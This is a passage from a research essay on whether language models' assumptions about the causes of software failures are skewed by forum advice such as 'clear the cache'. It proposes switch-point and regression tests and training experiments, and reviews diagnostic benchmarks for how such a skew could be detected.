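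With enough switch points, a researcher can work out the probability a model assigns to each cause without asking for any of them. If A drops behind B at 6.7 minutes, behind D at 12 and behind C at 48, then B is 1.5 times as likely as A, and C and D are each 1.25 times as likely as A. The four probabilities must add up to 100%, so A's is 20%. For a model whose probabilities match the forum shares, the switch points would be 25, 37.5 and 300 minutes. Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use the same principle in *Pandora's Regret* to score diagnostic models. If two forecasts disagree about the ratio between any two causes' probabilities, they lead to different orders for some check times.

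*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result. If an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals, we can use its choices to estimate the probabilities that govern its environment, within a margin of error. The condition is demanding, since a model that ignores stated costs would fail it.

Some models largely ignore the stakes stated in a prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100 points, answering makes sense only when confidence is above 99%. The models almost never declined, although GPT-5 mini's average confidence on the hardest questions was 67% when penalties were high. If a model recommends clearing the cache whatever the stated stakes, it could have a very strong belief that the cache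 is at fault, or it could be ignoring the stakes.

Newer models may do better. Smolin and Wilder described the same trade-off as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. The strongest of the three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, changed its decisions near the correct thresholds. The two weaker models often changed theirs at different points depending on the description, so a troubleshooting study should describe the trade-off in several ways.

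A control can show whether a model is able to use costs. The researcher gives it the reference shares along with the costs and checks that its switch points fall at about 6.7, 12 and 48 minutes. Only then is it worth removing the shares and letting the model rely on its own. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) ran a comparable test in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, where a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to find a prize in one of three boxes and each look inside a box reduced the prize's value. Given the probabilities, it followed the best strategy in 94% of cases with reasoning and 20% without. (It managed 23% with reasoning but no probabilities, which is unsurprising because it had no way to know them.)

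Researchers can also use a model's stated probabilities and its choices to infer the costs it is acting on. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) takes models' stated probabilities of a medical emergency and estimates what ratio of costs would best explain their decisions to refer patients. In the app example, suppose that a model gives the cache (A) a 20% chance of being the cause and the configuration (B) 30%, but still starts with the cache when each check has a stated cost of 10 minutes. It is acting as if clearing the cache cost less than 6.7 minutes, or as if checking the configuration cost more than 15. The higher cost for the configuration check could be reasonable, since an inexperienced user might damage the file while editing it.

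### Forbidding the fix

In the third test, the cache can't be cleared, for instance because company policy forbids it. This doesn't change the probability of A. The researcher can then offer a slower way to check A, such as setting up a new user profile with an empty cache, which takes 20 minutes. With this slower check, a model with the forum shares should still check the cache first, while one with the reference shares should check it third, after B and D. Breese and Heckerman analyse reversible changes of this kind, in which someone alters a setting, watches what happens and then changes it back.

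A different test is to tell the model that the user has already cleared the cache without success. That failure is evidence against damaged cached files as the cause, and it rules them out if clearing the cache always fixes them. A model that recommends clearing the cache again is repeating common advice, whatever it believes about the cause and however little effort the check takes.

The tests should therefore distinguish three explanations for the same advice:

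| Question | Reference shares | Forum shares | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the most likely cause? | B | A | Any |
| What comes first if clearing the cache takes 2 minutes? | A | A | A |
| What if it takes 15 minutes? | B | A | A |
| What if it takes 30 minutes? | B | B | A |
| What if clearing it has already failed? | B | B | A |

A model's advice could realistically come from habit rather than a wrong belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated models' beliefs and preferences as they moved around simple grid worlds described in text. Some of their failures seemed to come from how they acted on the information they needed, which they already had. A troubleshooting model with the same problem could have an accurate prior and still recommend clearing the cache to everyone, and better base rates would not change its advice.

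## Tracing a model's skew to its training data

Something other than forum text might lead a model to overestimate how often damaged cached files cause crashes. Manuals also recommend clearing the cache, and the people who rate chatbots' answers during post-training may prefer easy fixes. No study found so far has traced a model's assumptions about software faults to forum text. The best evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, in which researchers changed how often a claim appeared in the training text. The models' answers moved in the same direction, but in one experiment the effect was ten times as large for one model as for another.

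### Separating forum influence from accuracy

Suppose that a model's share for each cause depends on both the forum share and the reference share:

m ∝ qᵇ × pᶜ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the weights b and c show how closely the model follows each set of shares. In the invented example of the app that would not start, a model that weights both equally (b = c = 0.5) would have these shares:

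| Cause | Forum share (q) | Reference share (p) | √(q × p) | Model share (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged cached files | 50% | 20% | 0.316 | 33.5% |
| B: wrong configuration | 20% | 30% | 0.245 | 26.0% |
| C: defect in the new code | 10% | 25% | 0.158 | 16.8% |
| D: incompatible dependency | 20% | 25% | 0.224 | 23.7% |

A researcher knows the three sets of shares and has to work out the weights. Taking the logarithm of the odds between any two causes turns the formula into a sum:

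log(m₁ ÷ m₂) = b × log(q₁ ÷ q₂) + c × log(p₁ ÷ p₂)

C and D have the same reference share, so the second term is zero for that pair. D is twice as common as C in the forum and 1.41 times as common in the model's answers, so b = log 1.41 ÷ log 2 = 0.5. B and D have the same forum share, so comparing them gives c in the same way.

Measured shares contain errors, so a regression estimates the weights that best fit many symptoms together. Four causes provide only three independent log odds per symptom, so a study would need dozens of symptoms. If b, the weight on forum shares, is clearly above zero, forum shares predict model shares even among causes that are equally common in reality.

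The model never receives the reference shares, so the weight c reflects everything else that makes its assumptions more accurate, such as bug trackers, engineers' accounts of outages and rewards for correct diagnoses.

The weights don't have to add up to 1. If post-training made the model overconfident and doubled all its log odds, both weights would be 1 and the share for A would rise to 42.6%. The skew on A would grow from 13.5 to 22.6 percentage points, although the forum's influence relative to the reference would stay the same. A study should therefore report b ÷ (b + c) as well as the skew.

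### Choosing symptoms and avoiding false positives

If forum and reference shares rise and fall together, a researcher can't use a regression to determine which of them the model follows. When their log odds have a correlation of 0.9, the researcher needs about five times as many symptoms to get the same precision as when they are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, the researcher needs only a third more. The researcher should therefore look for symptoms where the forum and reference shares differ, and choose them before seeing any of the model's answers.

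Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, show how much a test can miss if it doesn't control for word frequency. They asked models whether one sentence follows from another. "X talks to Y" follows from "X whispers to Y", but "talk" is also the more common verb, so a model could answer correctly just by preferring common verbs. They split the questions by whether this shortcut led to the right answer. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, Llama 3 8B scored 74.0 on the questions where the shortcut worked and 61.7 on the rest.

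They then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, and the scores became 85.2 and 62.5. A test with only the first kind of question would have shown an improvement of 11 points, when the model had hardly improved on the second kind. (The verb frequencies came from a general word list, so they only approximate what the models had read.)

Errors in the reference shares can also make a model look as if it follows forums when it doesn't. Suppose a model follows the true reference shares exactly, and these vary as widely as the forum shares and have a correlation of 0.5 with them. If 30% of the variation in the measured reference shares is error, the regression gives weights of about 0.18 for the forum and 0.64 for the reference, when the correct weights are 0 and 1. The forum shares receive some weight because they help predict the true shares,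 which the reference measures imperfectly. Reference samples of 100 failures per symptom could easily contain this much error, so the analysis has to correct for it.

### Counting what the model read

The forum share should be measured in the text the model was trained on, including duplicates. This is possible for a few open models. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often about 10,000 terms appear in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data. Searching the exact sequences the model had processed took about a day on 900 processors.

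"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" examines when a model represents a type of fact simply enough that one linear formula can lead from, say, any musician to that musician's instrument. How well such a formula worked correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms appeared together in the training data, but at only 0.66 and 0.59 with how often each appeared overall. For troubleshooting, this suggests counting how often "clear the cache" appears alongside a particular symptom rather than how often it appears overall.

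Even terms that appear in the same document may be unrelated. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, studied whether models understand medical abbreviations. Many documents that contain both "CA" and "cancer" use "CA" to mean California, so they had GPT-4o read up to 500 matching documents for each abbreviation and estimate how many used the medical meaning. The corrected counts correlated with different models' accuracy at 0.56 to 0.72, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the raw counts. Counts of generic fixes need a similar check, because "I cleared the cache" often appears in posts by people whose app still crashes.

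Training a model oneself is a simpler way to know what its training data contains. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counted how often facts appeared in a corpus taken from Wikipedia, then trained several models on that corpus.

### The closest precedents

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) took the three measurements for diseases that the regression needs for software faults. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for demographic groups in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text corpus. They then measured the probability that models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", using ten wordings. For 15 of the diseases, they also had official American figures on how common the disease is in each group.

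The main tests used Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile, and compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The models' rankings of the groups had a tau near zero with the real figures and usually a higher tau with the counts from the Pile. This looks like the pattern the forum hypothesis predicts.

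However, the models didn't follow the Pile closely either. The race or ethnicity that a model ranked first for a disease often differed from the one most common in the text. For gender, larger models generally followed the text less closely. The counts were rough because Chen and colleagues had no practical way to separate "white" as a description of people from "white" in "white blood cells".

The comparison has a deeper problem because the official figures give the chance that a member of a group has the disease, while the test sentence is about which group most patients belong to. In a hypothetical case where a disease affects 8% of a group that makes up 1% of the population and 5% of a group that makes up 60%, the larger group has over 37 times as many patients. A model that ranked the larger group first would be right about the sentence but would be marked wrong against the official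 figures. Text counts also tend to follow group size, so part of the models' agreement with the Pile could be accurate knowledge. A study of failures must likewise compare a model's answers with how common each cause is among failures with the symptom, rather than with how often each cause produces the symptom.

In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) counted how often causal statements appeared in OLMo's corpus. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times, while the reverse appeared 99 times. They also asked OLMo and another open model, BLOOM, whether each relation was true. Accuracy was higher for relations that appeared more often, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.95 for exact phrases. These correlations use averages for groups of relations with similar counts, which hides the variation among individual relations.

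The correlation also can't separate the effect of frequency from that of truth, since correct statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones. In a more useful additional experiment with OLMo, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between things with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted each correct statement 1,000 times into ordinary documents. They then added the reverse statement between 0 and 1,000 times and fine-tuned the model on these documents. The more often the reverse statement appeared, the less often the model confirmed the correct one.

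This shows that competing text can weaken a correct belief. But the questions covered only whether one thing causes another, not how common a cause is.

A model's beliefs about frequency may depend more on the proportion of text that supports them than on the amount. Jia and colleagues tested models on 12 disputed medical claims and estimated how many training documents supported each one. OLMo's corpus had about 46,000 documents that linked vaccines to autism and only about 330 that recommended magnets for arthritis. But supporting documents made up 31% of those that took a side on vaccines and 66% of those that took a side on magnets. Three models with public training data all failed to deny the magnet claim. Across the 12 claims, the supporting share predicted how often two of these models repeated a claim better than the raw count did. Twelve claims is a small sample, but the result supports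 using forum shares rather than totals.

Jia and colleagues also compared how often 100 medical terms appeared in OLMo's corpus and in hospital discharge notes, and found a correlation of only 0.15. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in the notes but in only about 12 documents in the corpus. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. Models can therefore be wrong about things that are common in practice but rare online, which might include routine software faults that people fix without writing about them.

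### Whether larger models escape the bias

The colour studies have a more direct reference than Cross-Care. For *The World of an Octopus*, people rated how often 521 objects appear in each of 11 colours. Reporting bias makes text a poor guide to these ratings. For example, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books. The study's models, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.63 with the text counts, compared with 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings.

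Liu and colleagues tested much larger models on the same objects. The largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, named the most typical colour 64.9% of the time after seeing five solved examples. The score would be 36.3% for always choosing the colour that appears most often with the object in Google Books.

Their results also permit a rough version of the regression test. The text counts had a correlation of 0.442 with people's ratings. From this figure and a model's correlations with each of the two, we can calculate the weight on the text with people's ratings held fixed. For the smallest PaLM model it is

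(0.620 − 0.526 × 0.442) ÷ (1 − 0.442²) = 0.48

and the weight on people's ratings comes from swapping 0.620 and 0.526.

| PaLM model | Examples given | Correlation with people | Correlation with text | Weight on people | Weight on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 62 billion | 5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 540 billion | 5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
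| 540 billion | 0 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

These weights are approximate because each correlation is an average over objects. They are also based on rankings, so they aren't on the same scale as b and c. With five examples, larger models followed people more and the text less, but the text still mattered for the largest. Without examples, the largest model followed the text far more than it followed people. Someone who asks a chatbot about a crash doesn't usually provide five solved cases first, although today's chatbots depend much less on examples than PaLM did in 2022.

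The text counts came from books and included a colour only when it came directly before the object's name. They would have missed "most bananas are yellow", which may well have been in the models' training data. A better count could therefore give the text a larger weight. It could also show that the models had learned the right colours from text and so had less bias to overcome.

A study of single words also found less reliance on frequency in larger models. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, showed that a model's prediction for the next token has roughly this form:

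P(token | context) ∝ (overall frequency of the token)^λ × (fit with the context)

The exponent λ works like b in the regression. The token's overall frequency acts as a full prior when λ is 1 and has no effect when λ is 0. The exponent fell as the models read more coherent text, but stayed high when the words were shuffled. It was generally lower in larger models, and training for reasoning or mathematics significantly reduced it in 12 of 13 cases.

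The frequency here is how common a word is in all text, not how often a fix follows a symptom. It could still interfere with the regression, because a model might favour a cause with a more common name when the question is short, whatever forum users recommend. The regression should therefore include the overall frequency of each cause's name as a third predictor.

Familiar associations can still cause errors in recent models that have learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. In a set of 500 everyday questions like this, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

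One explanation is that a model chooses a common association over the correct one when the common one appears much more often in its training text. The proof assumes that the details of the question don't change the relative odds of the two, so the model answers based on how common each was in training, as it might when given a one-sentence crash report.

Hu and colleagues did not measure training frequencies, and their one related test went against the simplest version of the theory. In 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, all the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They conclude that models are misled by an association between a person and a particular fact, rather than by fame in general. By the same reasoning, the popularity of "clear the cache" across all forums might poorly predict what a model assumes about one kind of crash.

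### Why a correlation is not enough

Even if the regression finds a forum weight of 0.5, the model could have learned nothing from forums. Google's help page for Pixel phones and many manuals recommend the same generic fixes as forum users do. If manufacturers and forums recommend similar fixes for the same symptoms, the forum shares will predict the model's answers even if its training text included no forum threads. Adding the manuals' shares to the regression would help, but no researcher can measure every source.

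Post-training could also skew a model toward the fixes that forum users recommend. People who rate a chatbot's answers may prefer fixes they could try themselves, which are often the ones recommended in forums. Comparing a model before and after post-training would show how much of the skew was already there.

Models could also influence the forums. Some forum answers now come from chatbots, so recent threads may reflect what earlier models recommended. Using only threads from before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022 would avoid most of this problem.

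Open models allow a stronger test without new training. OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from several points in its training, and Merullo and colleagues' method can count what appeared in the training text between those points. If the text was in random order, some symptoms will, by chance, have more generic answers than usual in a given stretch. A researcher could check whether the model's share for damaged cached files then rose for those symptoms. Manuals and human preferences could hardly produce that pattern. However, the effect of one stretch might be too small to detect, particularly late in training.

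### An experiment that could decide

The most convincing test would be to train copies of a small open model on sets of forum text that differ only in their share of generic fixes. Researchers have done similar experiments with other kinds of text, and each can inform the design of this one.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) has the closest design. The text described people in pairs, and the researchers used five levels of imbalance in how often each person's facts appeared in training. They always started from the same copy of the model and gave every person 40 sentences in total. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, the model's later preference shifted towards the person whose facts had appeared more often. But the average slope was 0.531 for Ministral and 0.054 for Llama, so an experiment with a single model could have found either a large effect or almost none.

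*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes an experiment on verbs that people use in one pattern but avoid in another, as with "explain it to me" and "explain me it". Tripling the usual pattern in the training text of a small GPT-2 model raised the model's preference score for that pattern by 0.73, while tripling the unusual pattern lowered the score by only 0.29. If forum advice works the same way, extra generic fixes could create a skew that an equal number of specific fixes would not remove.

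Generic fixes may have a further advantage because they are uniform. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. When incorrect answers made up 80% of the text and followed a consistent false rule, the models preferred them in 90.4% of comparisons. When the same proportion of answers contained random errors, a model still preferred the correct answer 63.8% of the time. Forum advice could have a similar imbalance. If 40% of answers recommend clearing the cache and the other 60% are divided equally among 20 specific fixes, clearing the cache is over 13 times as common as any one of them.

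For software faults, researchers could write threads about invented programs, which the model would not already know. They would write two replies to each question, similar in length and style, one with a generic fix and the other with a specific fix. Five copies of the model would train on the same questions in the same order, but with the generic reply in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the threads. A sixth copy would train on unrelated text as a control.

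The replies should mention only the fix, because the experiment tests whether the model infers the cause from it. After training, the researchers would use newly worded questions to ask about the cause and the first step to take separately, because forum text could change the model's advice without changing its assumptions about the cause.

If the two causes were equally likely to the model beforehand, its share for damaged cached files would depend on the forum weight like this:

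| Generic fixes in the training text | Forum weight 0 | Forum weight 0.5 | Forum weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The model should also answer questions about invented programs that were not in the text. If its answers about them shift too, it has learned a general assumption about failures, which is closer to what people suspect of chatbots. Otherwise, it has learned only facts about the programs in the text.

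Several checks would make the result easier to trust. One version of the text could have more generic fixes for half of the programs and fewer for the other half, keeping the total number of generic fixes the same. Another could replace the single specific fix with 20 different ones to measure the advantage of uniform advice. The copies of the model should also still agree on unrelated questions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) includes such a check, comparing versions of each model trained with and without conflicting biographies. For three models, the two versions made almost identical predictions on text that both had read, with similarities above 0.998 out of 1, but for GPT-2 the similarity was only 0.873. A difference that large could make it hard to distinguish the effect of the fixes from a general change in the model.

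Training three models at five proportions, with three random seeds each, would take 45 runs, plus the controls. That is affordable with models of around a billion parameters. The results on colours and single words suggest that the forum weight falls as models grow, and including several sizes would test this. The researchers could then give every copy the same post-training and measure the shares again.

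A positive result would show that forum text can create a skew, but real corpora mix forum threads with manuals and bug reports, and a model trains on all of them in one long run. A second experiment could address this by training two small models from scratch, one on a published corpus and the other on the same corpus with the troubleshooting threads replaced by other text of equal length. If both models overestimated the frequency of damaged cached files by the same amount, the threads would not be the source of the skew.

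## Looking for the skew in real diagnoses

If a model has learned from forums how common each cause is, its wrong diagnoses of real failures should lean towards the causes that forums favour. Several studies in 2026 tested models on repair questions, cloud outages and programming tasks, and the models were often wrong. But the studies mostly report how often the models failed or how their reasoning went wrong, not which causes they named too often. The results are therefore consistent with a skew but aren't evidence of one. Some of the data are public, so researchers could reanalyse them to look for a skew without running a new experiment.

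### What a skew would look like

A low score alone does not show that a model has this skew. Suppose two models diagnose the app that would not start, one with the forum shares as its prior and the other with the reference shares. The causes of the failures follow the reference shares, and the log sometimes contains the informative line from the earlier example. Each model names a cause with a frequency equal to the posterior probability it gives that cause.

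| | Forum prior | Reference prior |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 25% | 29% |
| Wrong diagnoses that name A (damaged cached files) | 53% | 22% |
| Failures due to C (a defect in the new code) that the model blames on A | 46% | 17% |
| Failures due to A that the model blames on C | 9% | 21% |

The skewed model is right almost as often as the other model, so its accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. The skew shows in its wrong answers, more than half of which give damaged cached files as the cause.

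The last two rows are the most useful. With the forum prior, the model mistakes C for A five times as often as it mistakes A for C, and A's forum share is also five times C's. With the reference prior, the ratio of the two error rates is 0.8, which is also the ratio of the reference shares (20% ÷ 25%). This follows from Bayes' rule. For any piece of evidence e, the chance that C produces e and the model then names A is

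P(e | C) × P(A) × P(e | A) ÷ P(e)

where P(A) and P(e) are the model's own probabilities. Swapping A and C replaces P(A) with P(C) and changes nothing else, because both likelihoods appear either way. The ratio of the two error rates is therefore the ratio of the model's priors.

A researcher can use this to estimate a model's prior from its mistakes, even on a benchmark whose designers decided how often each fault occurs. The method assumes that the model weighs evidence correctly and doesn't always pick the most probable cause, since always doing so would exaggerate the ratio. A model that misreads logs could have a lopsided ratio for unrelated reasons, so the pattern would have to hold across many pairs of causes and follow the forum shares more closely than the reference shares.

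Sticking with a diagnosis after contrary evidence is another sign of skew, but a weaker one as the evidence accumulates. Each log line like the one in the example favours C over A by a factor of three, so two of them put C ahead even with the forum prior. A model that still preferred A after five would have to start out believing that A was more than 243 times (3⁵) as likely as C. It is more plausible that such a model has stopped updating. A skewed model should also abandon rare causes more readily than popular ones, whereas a model that updates badly would keep whichever cause it named first.

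### Generic advice on repair questions

The test most like an ordinary request for help used questions from Reddit. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 991 questions: 350 about data recovery, 335 about phones and 306 about computers. Technicians with more than ten years of experience wrote a reference solution for each question.

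Some of the models' failings resemble stereotypical forum advice. On computer repair, Llama 4 Maverick tended to give generic procedures that ignored the device's typical faults. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, often produced long checklists that didn't put the most likely next step first. On data recovery, its weaker answers recommended software tools before dealing with physical faults, and sometimes suggested risky disk repair programs before the user had copied the drive. Overestimating how often software is at fault would lead a model to give this advice, but so would a lack of knowledge about hardware.

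If models blamed software too readily, they should do worse when the hardware is at fault. The published scores don't show this. On computer questions in English, the six models averaged 3.15 out of 5 for correctness on motherboard and component failures, and 3.08 on operating system and software problems. This is a rough check, because there were just 11 hardware questions and 17 software questions.

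Several features of the study could hide a skew. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded all the answers and may have missed technical mistakes. The technicians saw the five most upvoted Reddit comments on each question before they wrote their solutions. They could ignore bad comments, but if the comments influenced them, a model that repeated forum advice would match their solutions and score well. The prompt also asked for one concise paragraph combining the diagnosis and the fix, which makes it hard to separate a model's assumptions about the cause from a sensible preference for trying easy checks first.

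The comments in this dataset could also help test for the skew, because Rahman and colleagues noticed that some threads contained misleading advice. Two coders could record the cause implied by the top comments, by the technician's solution and by each model's answer, then select the questions where the comments and the solution imply different causes. When a skewed model is wrong on these questions, it should name the cause from the comments more often than other wrong causes.

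Rahman and colleagues report average scores for each type of problem, which can't show this pattern. However, they print their prompts in full, so a researcher could collect a similar set of questions and test current models on them. Technicians who had not seen the comments should write the new reference diagnoses.

### Scores that could hide a favourite answer

A benchmark with a fixed list of possible faults avoids most of this coding. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,000 diagnoses of faults that experimenters had introduced into two cloud applications. Six open models received alerts from the application and had to name the three most likely faults, with the type and location of each. The easier dataset has 152 faults of five types, and the harder one has 148 faults of 15 types.

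On the harder dataset, no model's first guess at the type of fault was right more than 10% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. The models did better at locating the fault, with a best score of 11%, against 2% for guessing. The best score for getting both right was 3.5%, against 0.1% for guessing.

A score near chance could come from random guesses or from giving one answer too often. The most common fault in the harder dataset, heavy disk reading by one of the application's containers (isolated units of running software), accounts for 17 of the 148 cases. A model that always gave this answer would be right 11% of the time, which is better than any of the six models did. In the easier dataset, high memory usage accounts for 26% of the faults. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, got the type right 24% of the time when it received all the information at once, so it would have done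 slightly better by always answering "high memory usage".

Riddell and colleagues list how often each fault occurred, but not how often the models named each one. They published their code and results, so a researcher could count the answers and compare the error rates for each pair of faults. The 48,000 runs repeat the same 300 faults, so they contain less information than 48,000 runs on different faults would. The researcher would also need forum shares for these fault types, which are more likely to come up on forums for system administrators than on forums for phone owners.

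The models had between 3 and 104 billion parameters and are no longer among the strongest. A skew in their answers would be evidence that the problem can occur, but not that current assistants have it.

### Vague causes for cloud outages

Models that explain outages from written descriptions often give causes too vague to be usefully judged right or wrong. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause, had GPT-4.1 summarise the rest, and asked eight models what had gone wrong.

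They then checked by hand 375 predictions from the three models they judged best. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and seven of those matched the engineers' explanation precisely.

In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model's diagnosis was an unspecified problem with "the backend service, API, or database" that handled uploads. This is vague but not clearly skewed, because those three components cover much of what can go wrong with an upload. It does leave out configuration, the most common known cause in the outage reports that Talluri and colleagues studied. If models regularly did this, they would understate configuration errors, but one example isn't enough to show a pattern.

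Tran and colleagues sorted the 276 wrong predictions by type of error. They classed 84 as hallucinations (false details), 73 as faulty reasoning and 16 as refusals to guess, which leaves 103 under "other". These categories don't show which cause the model named. The automatic scores don't help either, because they measure shared wording. Engineers often describe a cause in the form "A happened due to B", so a model can score well by repeating A from the summary even if it gets B wrong.

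The task is a harsh test of diagnosis because the models had only a short description of the symptoms, while the engineers had logs and measurements. In April 2022, for example, Gmail delayed some messages and rejected others. Many faults could cause those symptoms, but the actual cause was a configuration change that affected how Gmail managed its traffic.

This lack of evidence is useful for measuring a skew. A model given only the symptom must rely mostly on its prior, so its answers should approximate its model shares. The models made ten predictions for each incident, and coders could sort these into the same categories as the engineers' explanations. The difference between the two sets of shares would be the skew, at least for outages that companies chose to explain in public. The dataset and testing code are available, so a researcher could also generate predictions from newer models.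 Recent incidents would be best for this, because the older reports may be in a model's training data.

### Holding on to a wrong diagnosis

The 2026 studies contain more evidence about persistence, although it doesn't connect persistence to popular causes. Riddell and colleagues used GPT-5 to check the reasoning in 3,073 of their runs for 16 kinds of failure. These include anchoring, where the model settles on a hypothesis early and neglects plausible alternatives, and failure to update, where it keeps a claim that later evidence has contradicted.

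The paper plots how common each failure was but doesn't list the figures. The frequency of failure to update varied widely between models, and anchoring was more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models. When either failure was present, the proportion of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely.

Neither label records which cause the model held on to. The researchers' example of anchoring is a model that goes straight to high memory usage and never considers the network or the disk. High memory usage may well be a popular explanation on forums, but it is also one of the two most common faults in the easier dataset. A reanalysis of the runs labelled as anchoring could check whether models anchor on some causes much more often than the alerts justify.

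Agents, models that carry out a task by running commands over many steps, leave a fuller record. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones from seven models on programming and system administration tasks. For each failed run, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an account of the decisive mistake, and two people checked the draft against the record.

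The most common mistake, in 30.7% of failed runs, was acting on an unverified assumption. In another 3.7%, the agent acted before making basic checks, and in 4.1% it continued despite evidence that its assumption was wrong. The decisive mistake typically came at step 7 of a 27-step run.

In one run, an agent tried to create a folder with "sudo", a program that runs commands with an administrator's rights, and got an error saying that sudo could not be found. This meant only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder in the wrong place. Most writing about trouble with sudo is probably about permissions, so the agent may have followed that association. It may also have misread the error.

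Successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often. In 92% of successful runs, the agent reacted to at least one signal while it could still recover, compared with 37% of failed runs. Once a run was beyond recovery, 24% of agents kept trying to repair the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

Zhao and colleagues classify these mistakes by how the agent went wrong, so their tables don't show which faults it wrongly suspected. But they have released the annotated runs, so a researcher could search the commands and count how often agents reinstalled packages, cleared caches or restarted services in the roughly 280 runs where they repaired the wrong problem. The researcher would also need to read the agents' written reasoning, which should show whether they thought a package was damaged or reinstalled it only because that is easy to try in a disposable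 test environment.

### Explanations other than a skew

Missing evidence could produce many of these errors. Riddell and colleagues repeated their tests without the alerts from logs, and accuracy in identifying the type of fault fell by up to 13 percentage points. A prior matters most when evidence is scarce, so these results are well suited to testing for a skew. Removing the logs should make the models less accurate even if they merely lack information, but it should shift their wrong answers towards popular causes only if they have a skew.

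Weak reasoning can concentrate wrong answers on particular causes even without influence from forums. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by agents to find the faulty service in an application made up of many small ones. In one attempt, the agent reached the faulty service but never looked at its measurements, and blamed the service where the symptom had appeared. Agents that often do this will over-report the services with the most visible symptoms.

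Lu and colleagues group the wrong diagnoses by whether the agent left evidence out, misinterpreted it, or reasoned without support. When they added checks aimed at these problems, the share of correct answers rose in every combination they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. This suggests that poor handling of evidence causes many of the errors. The result doesn't rule out a bad prior, because better use of evidence would also reduce the harm a bad prior does.

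Zhao and colleagues also found that the mix of errors depended more on the software that directs the agent than on the model inside it. A skew learned in training should instead persist in a model when that software changes. Their runs would allow a direct comparison, since all seven models attempted the same 89 tasks with each of three such programs.

Caution is a less convincing explanation for the generic repair advice. It could explain why a model recommends restarting, which rarely does harm, but GPT-5.4 mini judged fewer than a quarter of the phone-repair answers from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 to be safe. A cautious adviser would also tell people to copy a failing drive before running a repair program on it. Post-training might still favour advice that sounds harmless, so a reanalysis should classify each answer by its risk as well as by the cause it implies.

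An older dataset about setting up software may be the best one for a first reanalysis. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models insert errors into working installation instructions. The errors include missing dependencies, incompatible versions, wrong file paths and mistyped commands, and the five main types occur in roughly equal numbers. Agents then had to identify the type of each error, and the correct answers are public.

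Equal numbers alone would not make the test fair, because an agent with accurate base rates would also favour the types that are more common outside the benchmark. The ratio of error rates gives a more specific prediction. In Lou and colleagues' count of fixes on Stack Overflow, adding a missing dependency was 1.9 times as common as correcting a dependency's version. If an agent's prior matched those shares, it should mistake version errors for missing dependencies about 1.9 times as often as the reverse.

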